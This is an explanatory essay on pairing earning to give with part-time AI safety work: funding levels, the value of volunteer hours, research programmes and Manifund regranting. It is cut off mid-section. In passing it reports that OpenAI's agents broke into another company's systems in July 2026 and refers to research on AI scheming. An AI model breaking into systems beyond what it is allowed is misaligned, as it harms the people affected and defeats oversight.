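# Combining earning to give with part-time AI safety work

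## What is earning to give, and does AI safety still need the donations?

Earning to give means taking or keeping a higher-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. The usual alternative is direct work, such as doing research, shaping policy or running a charity. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, some people combine the two by keeping a well-paid job, donating a good share of their salary, and working in the field on some evenings or weekends. Whether donating still makes sense depends on how much the field needs the money, and in 2026 people disagree about this because far larger sums may be coming.

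Most people use the definition from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good and has promoted the idea since 2011. In 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, a person counts as earning to give if they work a job that pays more than they would otherwise have earned and that they believe is morally neutral or positive, and they donate a large fraction of the extra, typically 20–50% of their total salary, to organisations they think are highly effective. Those are organisations that are short of funds and work on big, neglected problems. Because the definition relies on the person's own view of their job, an engineer who thinks their AI company does more harm than good doesn't fit it, even if a colleague who thinks the opposite does.

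80,000 Hours recommends earning to give to people who would be very good at a high-earning job and have no equally good direct option, and to people who are already in such a job and don't want to leave. Earning to give also suits causes that lack money more than people, and donors who are unsure which problem matters most, since a donor can change causes far more easily than a biologist can. But 80,000 Hours doesn't think it is typically the best way to have an impact. It suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather have you on the staff or receive, say, $30,000 a year from you. It also rules out harmful jobs, even where the donations look big enough to make up for the harm. Its cautionary example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it once featured on its website. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving the money away, and is now serving 25 years for fraud.

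### How the advice changed

In its early years, 80,000 Hours emphasized earning to give in its marketing, partly because the idea was memorable and journalists liked it. In July 2015, it published a correction and expressed some regret about the earlier marketing. Four of its staff had answered a straw poll on what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. They said 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%.

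People are now repeating the reasons given at the time. Organisations in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time or money, reported that they were shorter of talent than of cash. Some donors could already pay several salaries each, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, planned to spend billions. AI safety was one of the examples, an extremely niche subject that had gained Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy as donors within a couple of years. But the same post conceded that the talent shortage might be temporary, since a field that small could grow to absorb much more money.

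Hurford disagreed a month later in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, putting the right share closer to 50%, and possibly as high as 80%. The earlier estimate was based only on four colleagues' guesses, and Hurford said he had little confidence in his own.

Benjamin Todd's book *80,000 Hours* (Penguin, 2026) has not revived the earlier enthusiasm for earning to give. Discussing the book in EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd presented earning to give as an option for people who suit a corporate career or want one anyway, and who can then pay for others better suited to charity work. His example from the book was Fred Mulder, a student who thought he would make a terrible social worker and became a dealer in Picasso prints instead. *Which careers help the most people?*, part of 80,000 Hours' online career guide, tells the same story but states more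 plainly that earning to give is "mostly as a baseline" and that most readers can do more through research, policy, communicating ideas or building organisations.

### Doing both

All of this treats giving and direct work mainly as alternatives. A reader on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, objected that the 80,000 Hours article left out the option of doing both. The reader was thinking of people in well-paid direct work, especially in AI safety, who can give away tens of thousands of dollars a year. People can also fund their donations with an ordinary job and do safety work around it. The newer guide says the approaches are "not mutually exclusive" and mentions building a community on the side of another job.

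The part-time work comes in several forms:

- Some people assess applications for a grantmaking fund and recommend which ones it should pay for.
- Regrantors hand out a budget that belongs to another donor, at their own discretion.
- Volunteers lend an organisation a professional skill, such as accounting or software engineering.
- Others do research of their own in their spare hours.
- Field-builders teach introductory courses, mentor newcomers or run events.

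### How much money there is

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that total philanthropic spending on AI safety was less than $5 billion by mid-2026. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the article's author.

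Other funders are growing faster still, from a lower base. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table on the EA Forum, includes these figures for AI safety alone:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds a stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
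| Macroscopic, a smaller funder | $30 million | $100 million |

The total rises from $490 million to $1.7 billion, though some money may be counted twice because funders sometimes give through one another. The 2026 figures are also expectations, and at least one looks a bit imprecise. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, with about half going to global health charities. A full $1 billion for AI safety would leave nothing for animal welfare or Coefficient's other causes.

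More money may be coming. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of Anthropic might have about $370 billion to give away. If they pay out 10% a year, that would be $37 billion annually, and it could approach $100 billion if valuations double and payout rates rise. Berger's own forecast of about $40 billion uses essentially the same model, as The Next Web pointed out, and comes from someone whose organisation stands to handle some of the money. These forecasts cover donations to every cause, but if AI safety got only 5% of $37 billion, that would be $1.85 billion a year, more than the four funders in the table expect to spend in 2026.

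One of these conditions has now been met. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, valued the equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Many must wait to sell the rest, because most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). It would run to mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results. The seven co-founders face a lock-up of up to 365 days, with some of their shares eligible for release around halfway through.

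Some of the promises to donate those shares are much firmer than others. About half of the staff take part in the company's donation programme. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one pledged. The founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even the firmer pledges may be slow to reach charities. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, and Canelakes notes that these have no annual payout requirement. It is unclear how much of the money will reach AI safety.

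### Does another ordinary donor matter?

A software engineer might give $50,000 a year to AI safety. Coefficient plans to spend 20,000 times that in 2026. For this reason, some writers on the EA Forum now advise against earning to give. They argue that if tens of billions are coming, organisations able to spend the money well will be scarcer than money, so a capable person should found or join one.

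Coefficient's staff say much the same from the funder's side. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, they write that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody submits a promising application. Their examples include policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model ought to behave. Donors can't fill these gaps by giving more, because there is nobody to fund. Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a shortage of grantmakers also holds up much of the money that is available. This is the same argument as in 2015, though the sums are now much larger.

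Defenders of small donations argue first that timing matters, because a group that has to make payroll in January can't pay it with shares that unlock in May. 80,000 Hours makes a related point about slow funding in general, which is that the founder may have taken another job by the time a second funder says yes. Sceptics on the forum doubt that the founders' billions will arrive at all, because the very rich rarely follow through on such pledges. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) offers them some support. It quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The sceptics also point out that an organisation usually needs money before it can grow enough to use more.

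This seems right, but only for a limited time. If the employees do give in 2027, donations made in 2026 will have arrived only months earlier. Some staff money is also already available. A tenth of $232 billion is $23 billion, and although some of those shares may not have been sellable, even a small part of that sum would fund a lot of work in a field this size.

A more durable argument is that small donors can fund what the big ones won't. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) argues for new donors partly because there are areas and organisations that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, "is not well-positioned to support". Because of gaps like these, Coefficient Giving estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the least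 valuable grants Good Ventures makes. If that estimate is right, the engineer's $50,000 would do as much good as $100,000 to $250,000 of Good Ventures' marginal funding.

The multiplier shouldn't be taken quite at face value, partly because Coefficient wants outside donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* lists among the year's achievements more than doubling the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million. The multiplier also applies to opportunities that Coefficient's own staff have found and recommended, and an engineer choosing alone might do worse, or better if they know part of the field well. And the estimate dates from October 2025, before the surge. Since then Good Ventures has presumably had to go further down its list, which would make its marginal grant weaker and the multiplier larger. But Longview and the OpenAI Foundation may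 be filling the same gaps that made outside money so valuable, which would lower the multiplier. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

The remaining argument is about independence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The Next Web argues that as the next wave of philanthropy comes from shares in AI companies, the budget for scrutinising those companies will rise and fall with their valuations. If AI stocks crash, that budget will shrink just as the case for scrutiny gets stronger. A surgeon's or an accountant's donation doesn't depend on AI valuations in this way, but an Anthropic employee's does, however sincere the donor. It would take more than 700 people giving $50,000 each to replace that one grant to Redwood, though, so small donors can realistically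 offer a cushion for small groups that would otherwise depend on one or two funders.

To some extent the two sides are advising different people. The case for founding or joining a project is strong for someone who would be good at it and is willing to leave their job, and the small donors' defenders don't really answer it. For someone who will stay in their job anyway, donating probably still does a useful amount of good, though the only figure for how much comes from an organisation that is looking for donors. They can also give some of their time, which may be worth more than the donation if the field is as short of capable people as its funders say.

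## When is an hour of work worth more than the money it costs?

Giving time can do far less good than giving money. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and volunteers to do minimum-wage work for a charity. If the lawyer had worked one more hour at the firm and donated the earnings, the charity could have paid 100 people to do that work instead.

An hour of work is worth more than a donation when the organisation values the hour more than the donation it displaces. The lawyer's hour displaces a $1,000 donation, and the charity could replace that hour of work for about $10, so the donation is worth more. If the charity instead needed legal advice and would otherwise have paid another lawyer $1,000 for it, the hour and the donation would be worth the same.

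The example also requires that the lawyer can sell another hour and keep the proceeds, which most salaried people can't do. In *What About Non-Work Time?* (2011), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who was giving away much of his income, responded to a friend's argument that people with spare evenings should help out locally because they can't turn the time into money. Kaufman thought they often could, if slowly, through freelance work, new skills that raise their pay, or unpaid overtime that leads to a raise. He also listed uses of time that don't depend on earning more, such as looking for errors in charity evaluators' research. Persuading five people on similar salaries to give 10% raises as much as giving away half of your own salary, and he thought it was probably easier.

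### What an hour costs

The figures below are only an illustration, based on an engineer who earns $300,000 a year and gives 20% of it, or $60,000. They assume eight-hour days, 50 working weeks and fully tax-deductible gifts.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Donations lost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unpaid evening hours a week | 250 | $0 | $0 |
| Four-day week, same living costs | 400 | $60,000 | $150 |
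| Four-day week, still giving 20% | 400 | $12,000 | $30 |

Working in the evenings doesn't reduce donations because nobody would have paid the engineer for those hours. Moving to four days at proportional pay cuts the salary to $240,000, which is what the engineer used to have left for tax and living costs after donating, so keeping the same standard of living leaves nothing to donate. In the last row, the engineer accepts a lower standard of living and so personally bears most of the cost.

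Tax also affects the cost of each hour. If the gifts weren't deductible and the engineer paid 35% on the last part of the salary, the four-day week would reduce take-home pay by $39,000. The engineer could still give $21,000, and each hour would cost about $98.

Zero is probably slightly too low a cost for the evening hours. Suppose that spending those 250 hours on the day job would have earned the engineer a $10,000 raise. At 20%, that is $2,000 a year in extra donations, so if the raise lasted five years, each evening hour would have cost $40 in donations. The possible loss of a raise matters for someone close to a promotion, but hardly at all for someone whose employer pays by grade. The table also leaves out rest and time with family, which most people would want to count.

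### What an hour is worth

The other side of the comparison is much harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours advises asking the organisation whether it would prefer the work or the money, but admits that this isn't always practical. An organisation may also be too polite to tell a volunteer that it would prefer a donation.

Leaders of effective altruism organisations estimated the value of new hires in the *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which had 25 respondents from the forum itself. On average, they valued a junior hire at $272,222 and a senior hire at $1,450,000, compared with leaving the role empty. If those sums cover a year of 2,000 hours, they come to about $136 and $725 an hour. The engineer's fifth day, at $150 an hour, would then cost slightly more than junior work is worth and much less than senior work is worth. If the respondents had a longer period in mind, the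 hourly values are lower.

The employers gave much lower figures when they compared their first choice for a role with their second. The first choice was worth $88,737 more for a junior hire and $455,278 more for a senior one, or $44 and $228 an hour on the same assumption. These figures are better for anyone who would take a place that another good candidate wants. All the figures are employers' estimates of how badly they need full-time staff, and five tired hours a week are presumably worth less than an eighth of a full-time employee's work.

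In *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?*, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism writes that he averaged about $2 million a year while earning to give, and that he thinks his work at the Centre is more valuable. He could recall only two applicants he wanted to hire who should plausibly have earned to give instead, and both were making around $10 million a year. But West was describing people good enough to be offered a full-time job at an organisation that was recruiting, and few evening volunteers are in that position.

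### Volunteering and teaching

For ordinary tasks, part-time pay is a more useful guide, because it suggests what it would cost to replace a volunteer. One AI safety career-advising service pays an *Application Scorer*, a role meant for early-career professionals, $30 an hour to rate applicants against set criteria for two or three hours a week. An experienced engineer who did this for free would save the service about $30 an hour, unless the engineer's judgements were noticeably better. At that value, the work is a reasonable use of a free evening, but it isn't worth giving up a day of paid work.

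Teaching takes a longer single block of time. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised teaching posts in the summer of 2026 at ML4Good, which runs eight-day AI safety bootcamps in the UK, France and Hong Kong. The £2,600 fee covers the bootcamp, ten hours of preparation and five hours of wrap-up, or about £33 an hour if each teaching day lasts eight hours. An engineer who used paid holiday would lose no donations. Six working days of unpaid leave would cost $7,200 in salary, more than twice the fee.

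Some useful jobs are small and self-contained. The *SWE AI safety project guide* from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, suggests that software engineers fix known problems in the tools that safety researchers use. Anthony Duong did this over a few weekends for TransformerLens, a software library for studying how language models work internally. The team behind AISafety.com, a directory of resources for the field, asked volunteers to give four days in September to its *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026*, with free food and lodging. Someone can do this work without having to remember where they left off three weeks ago, and the organisation mostly has to check the result.

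Volunteers can also run whole courses. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week programme in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025 for people who couldn't leave their jobs or studies. Participants attended all day every Saturday and studied for about three and a half hours during the week, and 19 of the 21 finished. On average, they estimated that they would have had a 42% chance of finishing the same curriculum alone. One then won a place on a research programme and three found part-time AI safety roles. The course cost only A$899 per person, mainly because the venues were free and volunteers did much of the organising. The organisers reported these results while seeking funding for another round, and some participants might have found such roles anyway. Still, if even one of the three wouldn't have found a role without the course, the volunteers probably did more good than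 they would have by scoring applications.

A few people arrange their paid work around volunteering. One tutor, who called this "earning to volunteer" on the EA Forum, charged about $60 an hour to teach science and maths online to children with special educational needs, and volunteered about 30 hours a week for an effective altruism organisation. The pupils were at school during the day, so the tutor couldn't have sold most of those hours at that rate. Otherwise, by the lawyer's logic, the tutor should have taught for those 30 hours too and donated up to $1,800 a week.

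One commenter asked why a person whose work was worth more than $60 an hour to an organisation wouldn't take a job there. Another replied that few effective altruism organisations pay $60–90 an hour outside programming, and that a volunteer can move freely to whichever project seems most useful. The tutor added that some charities, such as mental health charities, can't afford to hire. This defence seems weaker in AI safety, where funders complain that they can't find enough good people to pay. A commenter also worried that the advice could sound like telling people to slack off in their day jobs.

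### Part-time research programmes

Someone who wants to try research can join a programme built for people with other commitments. The largest is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for three months. Its spring 2026 round was open to professionals with no research experience and had more than 130 projects, most requiring 5–20 hours a week. AI Safety Camp expected participants in its 11th edition to commit ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings. It had no money for stipends when it recruited project leads for that round. Arcadia Impact runs a 12-week programme for mid-career and senior professionals who want to work on AI governance.

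Getting into SPAR has become harder. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, has since received 6,000 applications for a single round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. An engineer who gets in has therefore almost certainly taken someone else's place. That person may have been planning to move into the field full-time.

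Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. Its staff had an AI agent search for past participants and then checked each case by hand. Kairos says in a job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, that it has trained more than 1,000 people, so the rate is up to about 8%. It calls its count conservative and believes it deserves credit for a large fraction of these moves, but concedes that this is hard to establish. It has just raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to expand.

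Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* reaches a similar figure with a more careful method. Arb looked up 101 people from three past camps and found that 21 had published their first AI research since attending. It then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. From this, Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 each. Only 24 people, about a tenth of all participants, answered the accompanying survey, and four of them called the camp pivotal.

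AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the assessment. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and the camp lists Arb Research among the organisations that grew out of it. The camp's fundraising page also cites 43 jobs, ten new organisations and $1.4 million in later grants to projects that started there. One donor who had led a project at the camp still had "no idea what the counterfactual impact is".

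A bigger problem for people who mean to keep their jobs is that these figures mostly count people who went on to work in the field, many of them full-time. Someone who did two good projects in the evenings and went on working at a bank would count as a failure, or not at all. So the programmes look like a fairly cheap way to find out whether to change careers, but there is very little evidence on how useful part-time research is by itself.

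Supervision may cancel out much of the value of a mentee's work. SPAR expects most mentors to spend 2–15 hours a week, depending on how many people they take on, and recent rounds have had about three mentees per mentor. A mentor who gives six hours a week to three people spends two hours on each. If a mentee works ten hours a week, their work is worth more than the mentor's time only if an hour of the mentor's time is worth less than five of the mentee's. A leading researcher's hour may well be worth five or more of a complete beginner's. In that case, the mentoring is worthwhile only because of what the mentee does later, which is likely to be worth much more if they stay in the field.

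### Does divided attention ruin research?

Research is harder to fit around a job than marking applications is, because it requires holding a problem in mind for a long time. One scientist who combined his own research with consulting wrote on the EA Forum that switching between projects several times a week slowed him down, and that he felt obliged to put his clients' work first even when he thought his own mattered more. Employees with demanding managers can feel the same obligation.

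Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues almost the opposite, that people should take hobbies more seriously as a way to do important work. A paid researcher has to find something both important and immediately fundable, he thinks, and usually compromises on both. As a graduate student, he wanted to improve solar cells. He co-wrote two papers in his official research that collected about 1,900 citations between them, but he thinks they had no chance of leading to better cells. At least two solar companies ended up using simulation code that he had tidied up and released in his spare time. He began working on AI safety in 2019, also in his spare time, writing posts and comments around a full-time job and two young children, and eventually won a grant to do it full-time.

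Byrnes's experience also supports part of the objection. When his day job was a laser-sensor project for self-driving cars that he cared about, he thought about it in the shower and his safety work slowed down. When he was moved to military navigation software, which excited him much less, his safety work sped up. If he is typical, the number of free hours matters less than whether people spend them thinking about their jobs. This is a problem for earning to give, because the best-paid jobs tend to be hard to stop thinking about after work. An engineer with a dull, secure $200,000 job may be better placed to do research than one with an absorbing $400,000 job, though the second can give more.

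Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, managed the combination for longer. He worked full-time for about seven years, five of them as a data scientist, while also volunteering a lot, and he co-founded the research charity Rethink Priorities. During that period, he worked at his day job for about four hours, took a break of two or three hours, and then spent about four more on charity research. He limited email and meetings to two days a week. He aimed to be a good employee but not a star, and accepted slower promotion as a result. Few employers allow a schedule like this, and the slower promotion is the same hidden cost as the engineer's missed raise.

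Wildeford later moved to charity research full-time, and Byrnes moved to full-time AI safety work as soon as he could get funding. Kaufman, by contrast, contributed mainly money for years. 80,000 Hours shows him earning $250,000 at Google and giving away half, nearly twice the $65,000 salary it uses for the head of a nonprofit. In 2022 he left to work on detecting new pandemics in wastewater, and he now expects most of his impact to come from that work, even though his family gives much less. He sees many projects that mainly need dedicated people to start them.

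These moves could mean that the combination worked. Wildeford and Byrnes tested their interest in research while their jobs supported them, and they had research to show when they left. But both stopped dividing their time once they no longer had to, which suggests they didn't think it was the best way to do research. The second reading seems more convincing for anyone who wants to keep doing both for decades. Full attention doesn't guarantee progress either. Kaufman once spent two months between jobs interviewing people about why AI researchers disagreed over the risks, but he made little progress on the main disagreements and found the work too lonely.

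Three careers are too few to settle this, especially since people rarely write about hobbies that led nowhere. Only Byrnes's research was mainly about AI safety, and he doesn't present his earlier jobs as earning to give. Rethink Priorities worked mostly on subjects such as animal welfare, nuclear security and mental health.

A reader of Byrnes's draft knew several people who had put huge amounts of time into side projects that were going nowhere. They could always excuse the lack of results because they were never trying that hard, whereas a serious full-time attempt would have persuaded them to stop. Byrnes replied that people should drop such projects, which is sensible but hard to do. A programme with an end date may help. SPAR's *Mentor* listing requires midterm and final reports, so it should become obvious within three months if a project isn't working.

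## How do part-time regrantors work, and what have they funded?

Someone who can't give a research problem their full attention may still be able to judge other people's projects. One of the most independent ways to do this part-time is regranting, which means giving out another donor's money at your own discretion. Manifund, a US charity that runs a funding website, says regrantors should ideally have at least five hours a month for the work.

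A grant through Manifund goes roughly like this:

1. A donor gives money to Manifund and either chooses which regrantors get it or lets Manifund decide.
2. A regrantor looks for something to fund. Applicants post proposals on the website, but Manifund also wants active grantmaking, where the regrantor notices a gap and recruits someone to fill it.
3. The regrantor talks to the applicant, settles on an amount and publishes the reasons for the grant.
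4. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable purpose. Manifund can veto any grant but says it strongly defers to the regrantor, though it looks harder at grants to a regrantor's own projects.
5. Manifund pays the recipient, sometimes less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation.

No committee has to agree. That makes the process fast, but it also means that a lot depends on who the regrantor is.

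### Who pays and who decides

Someone who earns to give could take part in three ways. They can fund another person's budget, which leaves their free time alone. Manifund (2025) recommends this to people who donate at least $50,000 a year, worry about AI, and don't want to spend much time getting to know the field. They can spend a budget that others supply, which takes free time but none of their own money. Or they can become self-funded regrantors, who supply the money and also use their free time to decide where it goes.

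Most regrantors so far have been people in direct work. The first ten Manifund announced for 2025 included staff at Google DeepMind, at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Manifund prefers people whose jobs already bring them leads. In 2025 it mostly avoided inviting professional grantmakers, who have other ways to move money, but in 2026 it was keen to include some from the large funders. Its wish list for 2026 named more than 30 possible regrantors, only two of them listed as investors. A surgeon or an accountant is therefore much more likely to be useful as a donor than as a regrantor, though an engineer at an AI company might have both the money and the contacts.

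### The FTX Future Fund's trial

The model comes from the Future Fund, a philanthropy that Bankman-Fried's FTX launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program* (2022), leopold and Beckstead offered budgets to "independent part-time grantmakers" who might know of projects that the fund's own staff would miss. Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas and deal with the recipients themselves. The fund screened each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and paid the recipient. It also paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants. Unspent budgets expired after six months.

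*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), written by the fund's own staff, is the main account of the results. After a pilot with about 20 people, the fund expanded in April to more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million for them. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff typically reviewed a recommendation within 72 hours. By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these, worth $11 million, were for AI.

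Most of the money went to a few large grants. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 totaled $23 million, while the 110 smallest, each under $50,000, totaled about $2 million. The largest grant gave Ought $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and presumably accounts for almost half of the AI total. A more typical grant gave one researcher, Thomas Kwa, $37,500 to work on AI safety.

The best example of why speed might matter is from biosecurity. A regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach took it instead of a law firm's job offer, which was about to expire.

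Beckstead and colleagues called regranting the model they were most excited about. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their open call, which had drawn over 1,700 applications. But that comparison leaves out the regrantors' own hours, which are the model's main downside if they could be put to better use. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. The staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor. They meant this as reassurance that the money wasn't being wasted. The estimate also suggests that the regrantors contributed more by finding projects than by judging them differently, which fits the staff's impression that they wouldn't have known about most of these opportunities.

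The trial was due to end around October, and the fund planned a more systematic review afterwards. FTX collapsed in November. The team resigned on the 10th, writing in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants (Fortune, 2022). A second Fortune article (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million across all its programmes by 1 September. No final evaluation of the regranting seems to have been published, so the only assessment of the best-funded test of the idea is the fund's own, made less than four months into the trial.

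Some recipients also faced demands to return money. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* notes that FTX's bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, and that many people with grants under $50,000 also received letters. Those figures cover all of FTX's donations, not only the regrants. Even when a regrantor chooses well, a project's staff can go unpaid if the donor turns out not to have the money.

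### Manifund since 2023

Manifund grew out of a charity set up to receive a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund, according to a member of its team who writes as akrolsmir. In 2023 it launched its own regranting programme with 14 regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, and about $2 million in all, mostly from one anonymous donor. Manifund chose not to pay its regrantors, because it suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives. It also chose to publish every grant with the regrantor's name and reasoning, whereas the Future Fund had kept its list of regrantors private.

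Manifund's public data page, *Where regrantors give*, showed in July 2026 that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million. About $2 million of this was granted in the 2025 cycle, which ran into mid-2026. These sums are tiny beside what Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, runs a larger programme of the same kind. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it lets around 40 people each approve fast grants from a budget of $400,000–500,000.

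About three-quarters of the 146 grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle were for $10,000 or less. Many were grants that a large foundation would rarely consider, such as $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo. As at the Future Fund, though, much of the money went to a few grants, with the ten largest making up over 40% of the total. Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. Joel Becker, then at METR, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney.

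Regrantors don't always stick to their plans. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had meant to fund individuals studying scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. He gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and admitted that this wasn't the kind of grant he had planned to make. Another regrantor paid for a YouTube channel about progress and for videos about free speech in the UK. A donor who wants all their money to go to AI safety would need to choose a regrantor carefully or agree on a restriction.

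### Bringing your own budget

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people with at least $50,000 to donate that year to become self-funded regrantors. Regrantors choose the grants, and Manifund handles grant agreements, bank transfers and fiscal sponsorship, which means it is the charity that legally receives donations meant for people or projects that aren't charities. This is useful for anyone with a donor-advised fund, because most of those funds pay only established charities, while many of the best small grants go to individuals for travel or a few months of research. Manifund can also arrange investments and loans, and it returns any proceeds to the regrantor's account for further grants.

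Regrantors also benefit from seeing proposals that might not otherwise reach them, and from reading one another's reasoning and discussing it in an online group or at dinners. Someone who would mostly support established charities gains much less from regranting, because they can donate to those charities directly.

The offer is partly for AI company staff. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and, until now, had good judgement but little cash. It wants them to fund part of their own budgets. These people often do direct work already, so they would be adding donations and grantmaking to a safety job rather than safety work to an ordinary job. Manifund has a financial interest in the offer, since it asks donors to contribute 5% to its running costs.

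### Two regrantors

Marcus Abramovitch is the clearest case of someone who became an AI safety regrantor while earning to give. He made his money from poker, trading and prediction markets, and was running a cryptocurrency trading fund when he became a regrantor. Manifund says he has donated about $1.5 million, more than 60% of his earnings, mostly to animal welfare. The $100,000 he distributed for AI safety in 2023 was other people's money, so his own contribution to that cause was mainly his time.

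Abramovitch's best grant was probably $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher. During the six months it funded, Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for studying what happens inside language models. He now leads model transparency work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Another $15,000 went to a project on brain-computer interfaces that couldn't start without more funding, and months later the money was still in the recipient's account. Abramovitch put his last $16,650 into research on how to present effective altruism to the public, partly because he didn't know how to pace his spending or whether he would get another budget.

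His public comments, in *Marcus Abramovitch*, also give some idea of how much time regranting takes. He spoke to one applicant for about 45 minutes before giving $24,000 to research on isolating a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons, and to another for about an hour and a half before giving $7,500 to a centre for AI journalism. He has since left finance to be a statistician at Mechanize, an AI start-up he had encouraged a friend to found. He also runs an animal welfare fund at Manifund, unpaid.

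Becker came from academic economics, according to METR's *Joel Becker*, and started regranting in 2023 with about $50,000. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he writes that he was mostly wrong to expect his large professional network to supply good opportunities. Only one of his eight grants came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only one other came from something he would have known about anyway. He found the work a "time-suck", but enjoyed it more than reading another post that didn't affect any decision.

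One of Becker's grants paid Robert Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Becker joined METR, where he co-wrote some of its most discussed research, and now works at Anthropic. Manifund cites his career as evidence that regranting helps people move into the field. Regranting may well have helped him, but he had already run a prestigious fellowship programme and could have moved into the field without it.

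Becker also expects each regrantor's grants to get worse fairly quickly as their budget grows. An individual comes across a limited number of good projects, so the first few grants look unusually strong. If he is right, Manifund should grow by finding more regrantors rather than giving its best ones much larger budgets, and its early successes are a poor guide to what another million dollars in grants would achieve.

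### Was one grant worth $7.6 million?

Manifund cites Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks as they train, as its main evidence that the programme works. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in 2023. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

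Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grants as if they had bought shares in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold increase, so the regrantors' $143,000 "stake" would now be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as the regranting programme's entire budget to date.

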